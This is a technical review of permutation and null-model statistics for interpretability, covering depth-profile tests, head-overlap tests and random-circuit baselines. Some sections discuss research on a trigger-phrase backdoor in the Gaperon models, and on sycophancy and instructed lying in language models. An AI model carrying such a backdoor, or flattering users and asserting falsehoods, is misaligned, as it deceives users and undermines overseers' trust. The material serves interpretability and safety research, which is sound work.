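Moran spectral randomisation comes from ecology. *BrainSpace* (Vos de Wael, Benkarim and colleagues, 2020) recommends it for brain data that don't map well onto a sphere. It needs only a matrix of closeness values $w_{ij}$. Here is how it works for 12 layers.

1. Write down the 12 by 12 matrix with a 1 for each pair of adjacent layers and a 0 everywhere else.
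2. Subtract each row's mean and each column's mean, and add back the overall mean. This separates the constant profile from all the others.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of the result. Besides the constant one there are 11, which are waves $v_1, \dots, v_{11}$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{11}$. The smoothest is positive in one half of the network and negative in the other, and the roughest switches sign at almost every layer.
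4. Write the observed profile $x$ as its mean plus a sum of waves with strengths $a_k$.
5. Flip the sign of each strength with probability one half to get a random profile $x'$:

$$x = \bar x + \sum_{k=1}^{11} a_k v_k, \qquad x' = \bar x + \sum_{k=1}^{11} \pm a_k v_k$$

In terms of the waves, Moran's $I$ is

$$I = \frac{12}{22}\cdot\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k a_k^2}{\sum_k a_k^2}$$

Moran's $I$ depends only on the squares of the strengths, so every sign-flipped profile has exactly the same Moran's $I$ as the original. It also has the same mean and variance, but not the same set of values. Some of its scores may be impossible, such as a negative total for a score that can't be negative, but this doesn't matter for a correlation.

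There are $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ combinations of signs, few enough to try them all. The sign flips form a group, because two flips in a row give another flip and each flip reverses itself. The test is therefore exact if flipping signs leaves the profile's probability distribution unchanged under the null hypothesis. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2,048, or about 0.0005. The two-sided minimum is twice that, because flipping all 11 signs turns a correlation of $r$ into $-r$.

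BrainSpace can also mix pairs of waves by a random angle, which gives unlimited random profiles. But the two waves in a pair generally have different eigenvalues, so Moran's $I$ is no longer fixed. Vos de Wael and colleagues advise using this version only when a test needs more random profiles than sign flips can supply.

NiSpace tested the sign-flipping method on 500 pairs of unrelated brain maps at each level of smoothness. At levels typical of real maps, the method's false-positive rate was inside or close to the range of 3.1 to 6.9 percent expected of a correct test. The rate was too high for very smooth maps, and also for maps with no smoothness, where a free shuffle is valid. NiSpace normally uses only the 15 smoothest waves, but using more helped with rough maps, so it makes sense to keep all 11 in a short chain.

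### Trends and short chains

The 2,048 profiles aren't always distinct. A straight line contains only six of the 11 waves, because the other five are symmetric about the middle of the network. Flipping those five changes nothing, which leaves $2^6 = 64$ different profiles. One wave accounts for 75 percent of the line's variance, so every random profile has an absolute correlation of at least 0.49 with the original.

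Deeper models don't necessarily solve this. An 80-layer model has $2^{79}$ sign combinations, but a very smooth profile still consists mostly of a few waves. In NiSpace's smoothest brain maps, two or three waves held most of the variance, so the null ensemble effectively contained only about eight distinct maps.

A more serious limitation is that sign flipping assumes a profile that rises with depth is as likely as its mirror image, which falls. This assumption may fail in transformers. If late layers have larger effects simply because they are closer to the output, most tasks' profiles will rise. Suppose two of them rise in a straight line. Their correlation is 1, and only one of the 64 distinct random profiles gives a correlation that high, so the one-sided p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. The test finds a significant match between the two tasks even if every task in the model has the same trend.

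A researcher can reduce this problem by averaging the profiles of many other tasks, subtracting that average from both profiles, and testing what is left. This tests whether the same layers are more important for both tasks than is usual in that model. But the result depends on which tasks are averaged, and a 12-layer profile has little structure left once a trend is removed.

### Choosing what counts as close

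The analyst chooses the closeness matrix, and this choice can affect the results a great deal. In the chain, the first and last layers have only one neighbour each. An analyst might reasonably count each of them as its own neighbour too, so that every layer has the same total closeness. The smoothest wave then runs steadily from one end of the network to the other and accounts for 99 percent of a straight line's variance instead of 75 percent. The share of random profiles that correlate with the original line at 0.95 or more rises from 9 to 50 percent. As with exchangeability blocks, the analyst should choose the matrix before computing any p-values, and ideally report the result for more than one matrix.

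Because the method requires only a matrix, it also works on networks that have no natural spatial layout. In *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes*, Bazinet, Hansen and colleagues (2023) asked whether connected brain regions have similar properties. They used Moran spectral randomisation for macaque and mouse brains, for which they had no spherical projection. Every property they examined was more similar in connected regions, but so were the values in the random maps, because nearby regions tend to be both similar and connected. After they accounted for this, the result held in macaques for neuron density but not for cortical thickness, and it did not hold in mice for the main pattern of gene expression.

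One could likewise ask whether strong edges in a transformer connect components that are important for the same task. The closeness matrix could come from depth, so that the null preserves smoothness across layers while the edges stay fixed. To preserve smoothness along the edges instead, one could build the matrix from edge strengths, averaging the two directions because the method needs a symmetric matrix. But heads in the same layer have no edges between them, so a matrix based only on direct edges would give them a closeness of zero.

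Another difficulty is that sign-flipped scores for individual heads can depend on which eigenvectors the software happens to return. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 143 non-constant eigenvectors. If closeness depends only on which layers two heads are in, 132 of these share an eigenvalue, and software can return any of infinitely many sets of eigenvectors for it. It is simpler to randomise layers and heads separately, by flipping signs in the profile of layer averages and shuffling each head's difference from its layer's average within that layer.

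The nulls in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, *Borrowed Geometry*, and the studies by Rai and Ganguly and by Bayat Makou and colleagues don't generate random depth profiles as smooth as the original. So they can't test whether two tasks favour the same depths more than smoothness would explain.

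## When do two circuits share more components than chance predicts?

Matching depth profiles can show that two tasks rely on the same layers. To show that the tasks share a circuit, researchers usually rank a model's heads by importance for each task and count how many appear near the top of both lists. Two unrelated lists will share some top heads by chance, and the expected number depends on the method used to draw random lists for the null.

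### The overlap of two random lists

Suppose a model has $N$ heads and each task's list contains its top $K$. The simplest null hypothesis is that the second list is a random choice of $K$ heads, unrelated to the first. A second list shares exactly $x$ heads with the first if it contains $x$ of the first list's $K$ heads and $K-x$ of the other $N-K$. Counting these lists and dividing by the number of all possible lists gives the hypergeometric distribution:

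$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{K-x}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

If two lists each contain $K$ of a model's $N$ heads, each head on the first list has a probability of $K/N$ of being on the second by chance, so the expected overlap is $K \times K/N = K^2/N$. Shuffling head labels freely over the whole model gives the overlap a hypergeometric distribution, whose formula gives p-values without the shuffles. The same formula gives p-values for the Jaccard index, which is $x/(2K-x)$ when the lists share $x$ heads.

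With 208 heads and lists of 15, the expected overlap is 225/208, or about 1.1 heads.

| Shared heads out of 15 | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 7 | 0.001% |
| 13 | $7 \times 10^{-17}$ |

The test is even easier to pass in larger models. With 1,024 heads and two lists of ten, the expected overlap is 0.1 heads, and an overlap of two heads gives a p-value of 0.004.

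### Backdoors and instruction tuning

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. The developers of the Gaperon models trained them with a backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin sequence. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the models' heads by activation patching in two ways. One ranking compared real triggers with fake Latin ones, and the other compared text in the target language with English text.

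The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, depending on the language and the model's size, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43. Under the hypergeometric null, the expected index is below 0.01 and five shared heads have a p-value below $10^{-6}$.

This null assumes that every head is equally likely to be on a list, but in the 8-billion-parameter model the trigger heads were mostly in the upper third of the network. Restricting both lists to a third of the heads triples the expected overlap, from 0.1 to 0.3 in a model with 1,024 heads. Five shared heads still have a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, so depth alone doesn't explain the result.

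The function of the shared heads is less clear. Both rankings measure how strongly a head pushes the model towards French or German text, and the heads for different output languages also overlapped, by up to 0.67. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over the model's existing language heads. Comparing these heads with those for an unrelated change, such as a change of topic, would show whether they are specific to language or affect the next word in general.

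*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. Each prompt contained a statement that contradicted a fact the model had learned. In each family, the base and tuned models shared eight to ten of the ten heads that most affected which of the two answers the model gave ($p \leq 3 \times 10^{-12}$). They also shared 28 to 38 of the top 50 edges ($p \leq 3 \times 10^{-93}$).

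Such a small p-value does not establish that two circuits have similar wiring. In Qwen, which has the weakest of the edge results, the circuits share 28 of 50 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.39. Pandere and colleagues had decided in advance to call an index above 0.6 high and one below 0.3 low, so they class Qwen's wiring as ambiguous. Two circuits that shared only 23 of 50 edges would fall below 0.3 and count as rewired, but their p-value would still be below $10^{-60}$.

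Instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights, so there was little reason to expect the two models' lists of edges to be unrelated. The size of the overlap therefore matters more here than whether it exceeds chance, and it would be better to compare it with the overlap between two searches in the same model with different prompts. The size also depends on the cut-off. All three families had an overlap index of 0.67 for the top ten edges, but 0.35 to 0.47 for the top 1,000.

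### Sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* used two sets of trivia questions. For sycophancy, the user states an answer and asks whether it is correct. For lying, the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false. A head's score on each task is the size of the difference between its average output when the answer is wrong and its average output when the answer is right. The study set $K$ to the square root of $N$, rounded up, so that the overlap expected by chance is always about one head.

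In Gemma-2-2B, the two behaviours share 13 of 15 heads, compared with 1.1 expected by chance. Phi-4 had the smallest overlap of the twelve models, at 40 percent.

The stricter null shuffles head labels within each layer. If layer $l$ has $n_l$ heads, of which $a_l$ are on the first list and $b_l$ on the second, the expected overlap becomes

$$\sum_l \frac{a_l b_l}{n_l}$$

The expected overlap is larger than $K^2/N$ when both lists favour the same layers. For it to reach 13 in Gemma-2-2B, both lists would have to be drawn at random from the same 17 heads, or about two layers.

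All eight models tested this way have p-values below $10^{-4}$, which is strong evidence that scores on the two tasks are not independent given the layer. But heads can also score highly on both tasks because they score highly on most tasks, and neither null accounts for this.

### Unrelated tasks overlap too

In one control, the study replaced the lying task with a question-answering task that still required judging correctness, and the overlap in Gemma-2-2B stayed at 13 of 15. It fell to 5 of 15 without the correctness judgment. Unrelated control tasks about sentiment and topic overlapped at 4 to 7 times the chance level.

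Five shared heads out of 15 have a p-value of 0.002 under the hypergeometric null, so the overlap would count as significant in an ordinary test, even though the study treats this task as a control. If tasks with little in common routinely pass a test, passing it can't show that two particular tasks share something special. A smaller p-value doesn't solve this problem, because it is still evidence only against the lists being unrelated.

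Comparing the 13 shared heads with the control task's five is more useful. The control task uses the same model and scoring method, so its overlap includes the effects of depth, head size and any general-purpose machinery. The eight extra heads are evidence of sharing related to correctness.

Comparing multiples of chance across models can be misleading. The largest possible multiple is $N/K$, which is about 14 for Gemma-2-2B and 71 for a model with 5,120 heads. An overlap of 87 percent in Gemma-2-2B is 12 times chance, while 79 percent in Llama-3.1-70B is 56 times chance. The study doesn't report which model the 4 to 7 range came from. If it was Gemma-2-2B, the unrelated tasks shared roughly four to eight of 15 heads.

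By that standard, the study's evidence that sycophancy and instructed lying share heads in Gemma-2-2B looks weak. In instructed lying, the prompt tells the model to assert something false. The ranked lists for the two tasks shared six of 15 heads, or 5.5 times chance, which is no more than unrelated tasks might share. In Qwen3-8B, the lists shared 25 of 34 heads. The study does have other evidence of overlap in Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of individual edges were very similar across the tasks.

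Overlap with an unrelated task exceeds chance by even more for features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many narrower patterns. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy and lying shared 41 of their top 100 features out of 65,536, while sycophancy and the sentiment of film reviews shared 24. The number expected by chance is 0.15, so even the overlap with the sentiment task was 157 times chance. The difference between 41 and 24 was significant ($p = 0.002$), and it measures what sycophancy and lying specifically share much better than a comparison with chance does.

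A full test would compute the overlap with sycophancy for many unrelated control tasks, then rank the overlap for lying among them, with lying itself included in the count. With two control tasks, the p-value can't fall below 1/3, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. The control tasks should also resemble the lying task in ways that don't matter to the claim, such as prompt length and answer format. Otherwise, differences in those features could explain why lying ranks high.

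Some of the overlap between unrelated tasks may come from components that all of them actually use. Comparing two tasks against that overlap therefore tests whether their sharing is specific to them. A researcher who only wants to know whether the two tasks use the same heads shouldn't subtract the overlap between unrelated tasks.

### When large outputs create the overlap

Heads with large outputs can rank highly on many tasks. The clearest example in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* is Gemma-3-27B, which the study left out of its main results. In this model, sycophancy and lying shared eight of their top 15 heads, 70 times the overlap expected by chance ($p < 10^{-15}$). But heads in the first layer produce outputs about 100 times as large as those in other layers, and they dominated both lists. The top heads' outputs pointed in almost unrelated directions on the two tasks, with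 an average cosine similarity of 0.06.

A within-layer null might have revealed this. Gemma-3-27B has 32 heads per layer, so if both 15-head lists came entirely from the first layer, the expected overlap would be $15 \times 15/32$, or about seven heads. An overlap of eight would then have a p-value of about 0.37.

To control for head size, the study compared the shared heads with random heads whose output weights had the same norm (overall size). It set each group to zero and measured the change in the gap between the scores of the model's two possible answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap changed by 3.91 for the shared heads, 0.61 for the norm-matched heads and 0.22 for ordinary random heads. In Mistral-7B, the difference was much smaller, with changes of 0.45 for the shared heads and 0.31 for the norm-matched heads.

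This control shows that the shared heads affect sycophancy more than other heads with similar weights do. It doesn't test whether the two lists overlap more than head size would predict, because the matched heads aren't used to compare the lists. Testing that would require shuffling among heads of similar size, with size measured by what each head writes, since the norm of the output weights alone is arbitrary.

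Ranking heads by activation patching makes output size less of a concern, because patching measures each head's effect on the answer. When the study ranked heads this way, sycophancy and lying shared 10 of 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 of 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Ranking by output size had given an overlap of 21 of 32 heads in the same Llama model. An overlap of three heads is still significant ($p = 0.001$), but it is weak evidence that the two behaviours use the same circuit.

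### Ties broken by head number

How a ranking handles ties can produce even more overlap than head size does. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with 1,024 heads to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared a dense model with a sparse one, in which training had kept 75 percent of the weights at zero. They scored each head by the number of circuit edges that passed through it, then compared the two models' top ten heads.

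The top-ten sets of heads had an average Jaccard index of 0.666, which corresponds to about eight shared heads out of ten. Random sets drawn from the 31 heads that appeared in any of the top tens had an average index of 0.199, and the p-value was below 0.001.

However, many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by head number. Suppose the same 100 heads tie for first place in both models. Picking the ten with the lowest numbers gives two identical lists, while picking ten at random in each model gives one shared head on average. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the index fell from 0.666 to 0.028.

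When the scoring method chooses heads by number, it no longer treats all heads alike. A test that assumes exchangeable heads can then produce a false finding of a shared circuit from the software's bias toward low numbers.

Sheng and Fu also compared models trained from different random seeds, and the results reveal the problem. For models with 90 percent of weights at zero, the average index was 0.95 when the software broke ties by head number. If each seed gives a model its own random initialisation, heads with the same number in two models have no particular correspondence. Each layer has 128 heads, so even if both lists came from the same layer, they should share less than one head on average, for an index of about 0.04.

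A further check used an attribution score that produced no ties at the cut-off. The dense and sparse models had an average index of 0.0058 across nine tasks, compared with 0.0053 for random heads ($p = 0.60$). The 0.0058 average corresponds to a single shared head in all nine tasks combined.

### Grouping edges creates overlap

Counting edges by head also raises the overlap, even with no ties, because two circuits that share no edges may still have edges that pass through the same heads.

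Suppose two models have the same 20 busy heads, each with an equal number of edges, and we draw ten edges at random from each model. Each draw will include about eight different heads, because some heads come up more than once. A given head has a probability of $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 0.40, of appearing in each draw, so about $20 \times 0.40^2 = 3.2$ heads will appear in both. The Jaccard index is about 0.25, even though the draws are independent.

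Sheng and Fu built a baseline for this effect from their own data. They gave each head as many imaginary edges as it had real ones, drew up to ten at random for each model, and grouped them by head. The average index was 0.250, so an observed value of 0.25 would not be evidence of sharing beyond what the number of edges per head produces. The tie-breaking rule accounts for most of the difference between 0.250 and 0.666.

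A second comparison used broader groups, each combining edges of the same type in the same layer. The ten highest-scoring groups in the dense and sparse models had an average index of 0.163. Whether this was more than chance depended on which of two nulls was used.

| Random groups | Average Jaccard index | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All groups equally likely | 0.126 | 0.04 |
| Probability depends on each model's scores | 0.155 | 0.32 |

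Some groups have much higher scores than others, so random lists that favour high scores overlap more. The first null ignores this and would lead a researcher to report significant sharing. The second null draws each model's groups according to that model's own scores, and it predicts an overlap close to the one observed.

A score-weighted null can hide real sharing, though. Suppose the same ten groups hold nearly all the score in both models. The random lists will almost always contain those ten, so overlap will be nearly perfect under the null, and the test won't reject it even though the models share all ten groups. The p-value of 0.32 therefore means that the lists don't overlap significantly more than the scores predict, and it doesn't explain why the same groups score highly in both models.

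The baseline can also vary a lot between comparisons. In models that had only supervised training, the index for these groups was about 0.14 with eight layers and 0.41 with four. Random groups gave about 0.15 and 0.39, so the higher index in the four-layer models mostly reflects a higher baseline.

Even two searches of the same model can overlap no more than the baseline predicts. In the sparse model, repeated searches had an overlap index of about 0.8, but there were so few groups to choose from that random lists reached 0.75 to 0.77. The order of the groups was more informative. A measure that compares whole rankings, with more weight on the top, was 0.86 to 0.88 for the repeated searches and about 0.4 for random orders.

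### Directions instead of sets

Two tasks can use the same head to write different information. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* found this for agreement with opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Several of the top heads for sycophancy and lying were also top heads for opinion agreement, but the direction in the model's activations that marked agreement was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Testing whether two tasks use a head in the same way therefore requires comparing directions.

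Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, describe a baseline for such comparisons. For each task and head, their method finds a small set of directions in which changes to the head's weights most affect the task. If $U_s$ and $U_t$ hold these directions for tasks $s$ and $t$, as perpendicular columns of length 1, their overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert U_s^\top U_t \rVert_F^2}{\min(r_s, r_t)}$$

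where $r_s$ and $r_t$ are the numbers of directions and the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U_s^\top U_t$. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Zhang and colleagues count it as significant if it exceeds 95 percent of the overlaps between random sets with the same numbers of directions.

This null has the same form as the hypergeometric one, with an expected numerator of $r_s r_t/d$ in a space with $d$ dimensions instead of $K^2/N$. It is just as easy to reject. A head in GPT-2 small has 98,304 value and output weights, and the method finds at most 100 directions per task, so the expected overlap is at most about 0.001. Anything that gives the tasks' gradients a common pattern can raise the overlap above that.

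Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so unrelated directions in a model can be far more similar than random ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the sycophancy and lying directions had a cosine similarity of 0.66. Random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would rarely exceed 0.04, but the 95th percentile of the study's null ensemble of 500 permutations was 0.50. The observed similarity is still significant, though by a much smaller margin than a comparison with random directions would suggest.

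### A ladder of nulls

Each null controls for something different, so the claim should match the null that the overlap exceeds.

| Null | What the comparison takes into account | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (hypergeometric) | The lengths of the lists | The two lists are related in some way |
| Within layers | Also how many heads each list has in each layer | The overlap is more than a shared preference for certain depths |
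| Size-matched, within layers | Also how large each head's outputs are | The overlap is more than a shared preference for heads with large outputs |
| Score-weighted | How each model's scores are spread over the items | The top lists agree more than random draws based on those scores |
| Unrelated tasks | Whatever most tasks in the model have in common | These two tasks share more than tasks in this model usually do |

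The shuffles in the first three rows get progressively stricter. The score-weighted null is a separate check, most useful when a few heads or groups hold most of the score. None of the shuffles can replace the unrelated-task comparison in the last row, because researchers can match heads only on properties they have thought to measure, and the comparison also reflects properties they haven't considered.

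Lasnier et al. and Pandere et al. tested their overlaps only against the first null. The sycophancy study also used the second null. Its control tasks give an estimate for the last row, but there are too few of them to compute a p-value.

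## How are random circuits drawn for comparison with one candidate?

Nulls for overlap only rearrange lists of components, but to test whether one circuit performs better than chance, a researcher has to build random circuits and run the model with each. Some studies draw edges, others draw heads or whole paths through the network, and they differ on whether a random circuit may contain parts of the candidate. A candidate can pass with one kind of draw and fail with another.

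### Random edges rarely form a working circuit

The simplest scheme draws a fixed number of edges, with every edge equally likely. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) used it for GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

A circuit can only respond to the prompt if some of its edges form an unbroken path from input to output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 36 head inputs (12 heads with three inputs each) and one MLP input. If a random set contains each edge with probability $p$, the expected number of unbroken paths is

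$$p\,\big[(1+36p)(1+p)\big]^{12}$$

In each layer, a path can skip the heads or enter one of the 36 head inputs, then skip the MLP block or enter it. The $p$ in front accounts for the last edge, which leads to the output.

| Random edges | Expected number of unbroken paths |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | about 340 |

The probability that a random edge set contains any path can't exceed the expected number of paths, so at most 7 percent of random 200-edge sets connect the input to the output. The rest score the same as an empty circuit. Beating them shows only that the candidate is connected. This may be one reason all 75 copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted beat every random edge set.

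### Random heads and matched layers

Drawing heads avoids this problem, because the chosen heads keep all their connections to each other and to the MLP blocks. But heads at different depths do different work, so a uniform draw may do badly just because its heads are in the wrong layers. Per-layer matching gives each random set the same number of heads in every layer as the candidate. (With several overlapping candidates, one would also want to preserve how many circuits use each head, which requires fixed-margin swaps.)

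Matching only the range of layers isn't equivalent to matching the number of heads in each layer. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) studied audio language models, which answer questions about recordings. Forcing 100 selected heads to attend to one speaker makes such a model describe what that speaker said. For the model Ultravox, Das drew two random sets from the same range of layers as the selected heads, and ten with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected heads. Both sets drawn from the range steered the model better than eight of the ten layer-matched sets did.

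Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, used layer-matched draws for a model that reads images and text. They tested 12 candidate sets, each made up of 100 heads that ranked highly for attending to the relevant part of an image. When they forced the heads to attend to a chosen part of the image, no candidate set influenced the answer significantly more than its random sets did (the lowest p-value was 0.14). When they stopped the heads from attending to the image at all, two candidate sets did more damage than any of their 250 random sets. The candidates were the same in both tests, so a comparison with random sets under one kind of intervention is weak evidence about the result under another.

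### Random paths

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, introduced a scheme that guarantees a connected circuit.

1. Start at the input and follow random edges forward until reaching the output.
2. Add all the edges on this path to the circuit.
3. Repeat until the circuit has at least the required number of edges.

Sampling by random walk doesn't make all connected circuits equally likely. For example, suppose a network has heads A and B in the first layer and head C in the second, every component reads from the input and all earlier layers, and the output reads from everything. This network has six paths from input to output. If the walk chooses each available edge with equal probability, it goes directly to the output a quarter of the time and through C alone another quarter. Each of the four paths through A or B has a probability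 of one eighth. The edge from C to the output is in half of all walks, whereas the edge from A to C is in one eighth.

The bias is larger in a real model. In GPT-2 small, these walks average 4.6 edges, while all possible paths average about 19, because there are far more long paths than short ones. Path sampling therefore favours circuits made of many short routes. It also favours edges into the output, since every walk ends with one. These edges make up roughly a fifth of a small path-sampled circuit but only 1 in 207 of the model's edges.

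Sampling paths still gives a stricter null than sampling edges uniformly, because every random circuit can pass information to the output. The null hypothesis is about the circuits that the random walk tends to produce, so a study should describe the walk.

### Three tests for six circuits

Shi and colleagues applied their scheme to six circuits. Two came from networks compiled from short programs, so the true circuit was known. The other four came from trained transformers. The IOI circuit and a circuit for naming a later year ("greater-than") were in GPT-2 small, and circuits for repeating earlier text ("induction") and completing Python documentation ("docstring") were in very small models.

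The sufficiency test asks whether the candidate is more faithful than random circuits. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate beats less than 90 percent of them. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and counted the candidate's wins. If the true share were exactly 90 percent, the number of wins would have a binomial distribution, with

$$P(X \ge 96) = \sum_{x=96}^{100}\binom{100}{x}\,0.9^{x}\,0.1^{100-x} \approx 0.024$$

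The probability of 95 or more wins is 0.058, so a test at the 5 percent level requires at least 96.

This p-value isn't comparable with one based on the candidate's rank. The jet-tagging circuit of Rai and Ganguly beat 192 of 200 random sets, for a p-value of 0.045 by rank but 0.0014 by the binomial test. The rank is used to test whether the circuit could itself be a random draw, and the binomial test is used to test whether it beats more than 90 percent of random draws. If a circuit truly beats 96 percent, its binomial p-value approaches zero as the number of draws grows, but its p-value by rank approaches 0.04.

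The partial-necessity test reverses the procedure by comparing the damage from removing the candidate with the damage from removing a random circuit. The candidate passes if, by the same binomial test, removing it does more damage than removing at least 90 percent of random circuits.

The minimality test checks the candidate for superfluous edges. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the candidate, removed one of the new edges, and measured how much the score changed. They did this 10,000 times for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for each of the others. The null hypothesis is that removing a given edge of the candidate changes the score by more than it changed in over 90 percent of these trials. An edge counts as superfluous if the test rejects this hypothesis after correcting for the number of edges tested.

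| Circuit | More faithful than random circuits with this share of the model's edges | Removal worse than for draws from outside the circuit | Removal worse than for draws from the whole model | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IOI | 90% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Greater-than | 90% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Docstring | 30% | Yes | No | Unclear |

The two compiled circuits were minimal, as expected. Shi and colleagues report in their main results that the docstring circuit is minimal, but they report in their appendix that it is not, and that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the added ones. The greater-than circuit remained faithful after losing about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit after losing about a fifth.

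A small circuit can be more faithful than a random 90 percent of the model because the random portion can miss edges the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges, a random 90 percent of edges contains all of them with a probability of only $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5 percent. Shi and colleagues therefore reason that if a candidate is the only mechanism for a task, a random circuit should ideally match the candidate's faithfulness about as often as it contains the candidate. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the docstring circuit did.

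The removal results depend on the type of ablation. For IOI and greater-than, Shi and colleagues found that replacing every activation in the model with its value from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the candidate's activations. So a random circuit as large as the whole model counted as less important than the candidate inside it. This didn't happen when they set the activations to zero.

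### Why the docstring verdict changed

The docstring circuit passes the partial-necessity test against random circuits drawn from its complement (the edges outside it), but fails against random circuits of the same size drawn from the whole model.

A random circuit drawn from the whole model can contain some of the candidate's edges. Shi and colleagues suggest that removing even a few essential edges may do as much damage as removing the whole circuit. The candidate needs 96 wins out of 100, so it fails if removing five of the random circuits does that much damage. Drawing from the complement avoids this problem because it excludes the candidate's edges.

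The docstring circuit's edges matter more than the edges outside it, but removing the entire circuit isn't reliably worse than removing a random circuit that may include some of its edges. This comparison doesn't show that the docstring circuit is unimportant, because the damage from removing a random circuit may come from the docstring edges it includes.

### How much a random circuit shares with the candidate

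The jet-tagging network is small enough to calculate the overlap exactly. The candidate has six of the network's 16 heads, and there are 8,008 possible sets of six.

| Heads shared with the candidate | Number of sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 1,512 | 18.9% |
| 2 | 3,150 | 39.3% |
| 3 | 2,400 | 30.0% |
| 4 | 675 | 8.4% |
| 5 | 60 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.01% |

The average overlap is $6 \times 6/16$, or 2.25 heads, and 97 percent of draws share at least one head with the candidate. So most of the 200 random sets used to place the circuit at the 96th percentile contained some of its heads.

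The test is still valid when random sets overlap with the candidate. If the candidate were a random set of six, it would overlap with the other sets in the same way, so it would be equally likely to have any rank among them. But overlap makes the test harder to pass, because some random sets contain the candidate's best heads.

Excluding the candidate's heads from the random draws can cause false positives. Suppose performance depends mainly on one head. A candidate picked at random contains that head with probability 6/16, or 37.5 percent. When it does, none of the draws from the other ten heads can contain it, so the candidate outperforms them all. A test at the 5 percent level would therefore reject the null hypothesis for about 37.5 percent of random candidates. If the draws can include the candidate's heads, many of them also contain the important head, and the error rate stays at 5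 percent.

Such vital components exist in language models. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed random sets of six layers from a small Qwen model and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Perplexity was 204,370 for a set that included the first layer but averaged 350 for the other sets. Any candidate containing that layer would look far more important than random draws that exclude it.

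The error is smaller when the candidate is a small part of the model. Kadir and Sonntag also excluded the candidate's heads, but their sets contained only 9 percent of all heads, so a random candidate would include any particular vital head about 9 percent of the time. A single head is also unlikely to explain their result, because the damage grew steadily as they added heads to the set.

If the candidate is large, there may be too few other heads to draw a random circuit that excludes it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared two sets of $k$ heads with $k$ random heads from outside both sets, for values of $k$ up to half of all heads. If the two sets don't overlap, fewer than $k$ heads remain once $k$ exceeds a third of the total. *Thought Anchors* (2025) had the same problem within layers. If the candidate contains 60 percent of a layer's heads, a matched set must share at least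 20 percent of the layer's heads with it. For such layers, the study replaced random heads with those that had scored lowest in its search, which makes the comparison easier for the candidate.

A third option is to fix the overlap, for example by keeping the jet-tagging network's strongest head, which performs well even alone, in every random set. This would test whether the candidate's other five heads are a good choice.

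| Random sets of six heads | Number of sets | Claim that a small p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 8,008 | The circuit beats most sets of six heads |
| No overlap | 210 | The circuit beats most sets made from the other ten heads |
| All contain the strongest head | 3,003 | The other five heads add more than most choices of five would |

About 75 of Rai and Ganguly's 200 random sets should have contained the strongest head. If all eight sets that matched the candidate were among them, the p-value for the other five heads would be about 9/76, or 0.12. The circuit's significant result might therefore depend mostly on this one head.

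Das shows how much the choice of pool can matter when testing part of a circuit. In each of three audio models, 66 to 74 of the 100 steering heads were also among the top 100 in a related text-only model. These shared heads steered the audio models better than all five layer-matched random sets drawn from outside the 100. Their advantage almost vanished against random sets of equal size drawn from inside the 100.

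| Model | Shared heads alone | Random heads from the same 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Ultravox | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| SALMONN | 77.5% | 86.4% |

(The percentages are the share of trials in which the model described the chosen speaker.) The first comparison shows that the shared heads steer well, but the second gives little reason to think they do so because they are shared. Overlap limits even the second comparison. If 71 of 100 heads are shared, any control of 71 heads drawn from the 100 must include at least $71 + 71 - 100 = 42$ shared ones.

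### When matching size is not enough

Mahale's study shows how drawing edges uniformly at random can mislead, even when the random circuits match the candidate's size. Mahale tested whether two analysts using different but reasonable settings would give the same explanation of how GPT-2 small performs IOI. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale summarized each circuit in a short statement about its size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers. The flip rate is the probability that the statements for two circuits differ.

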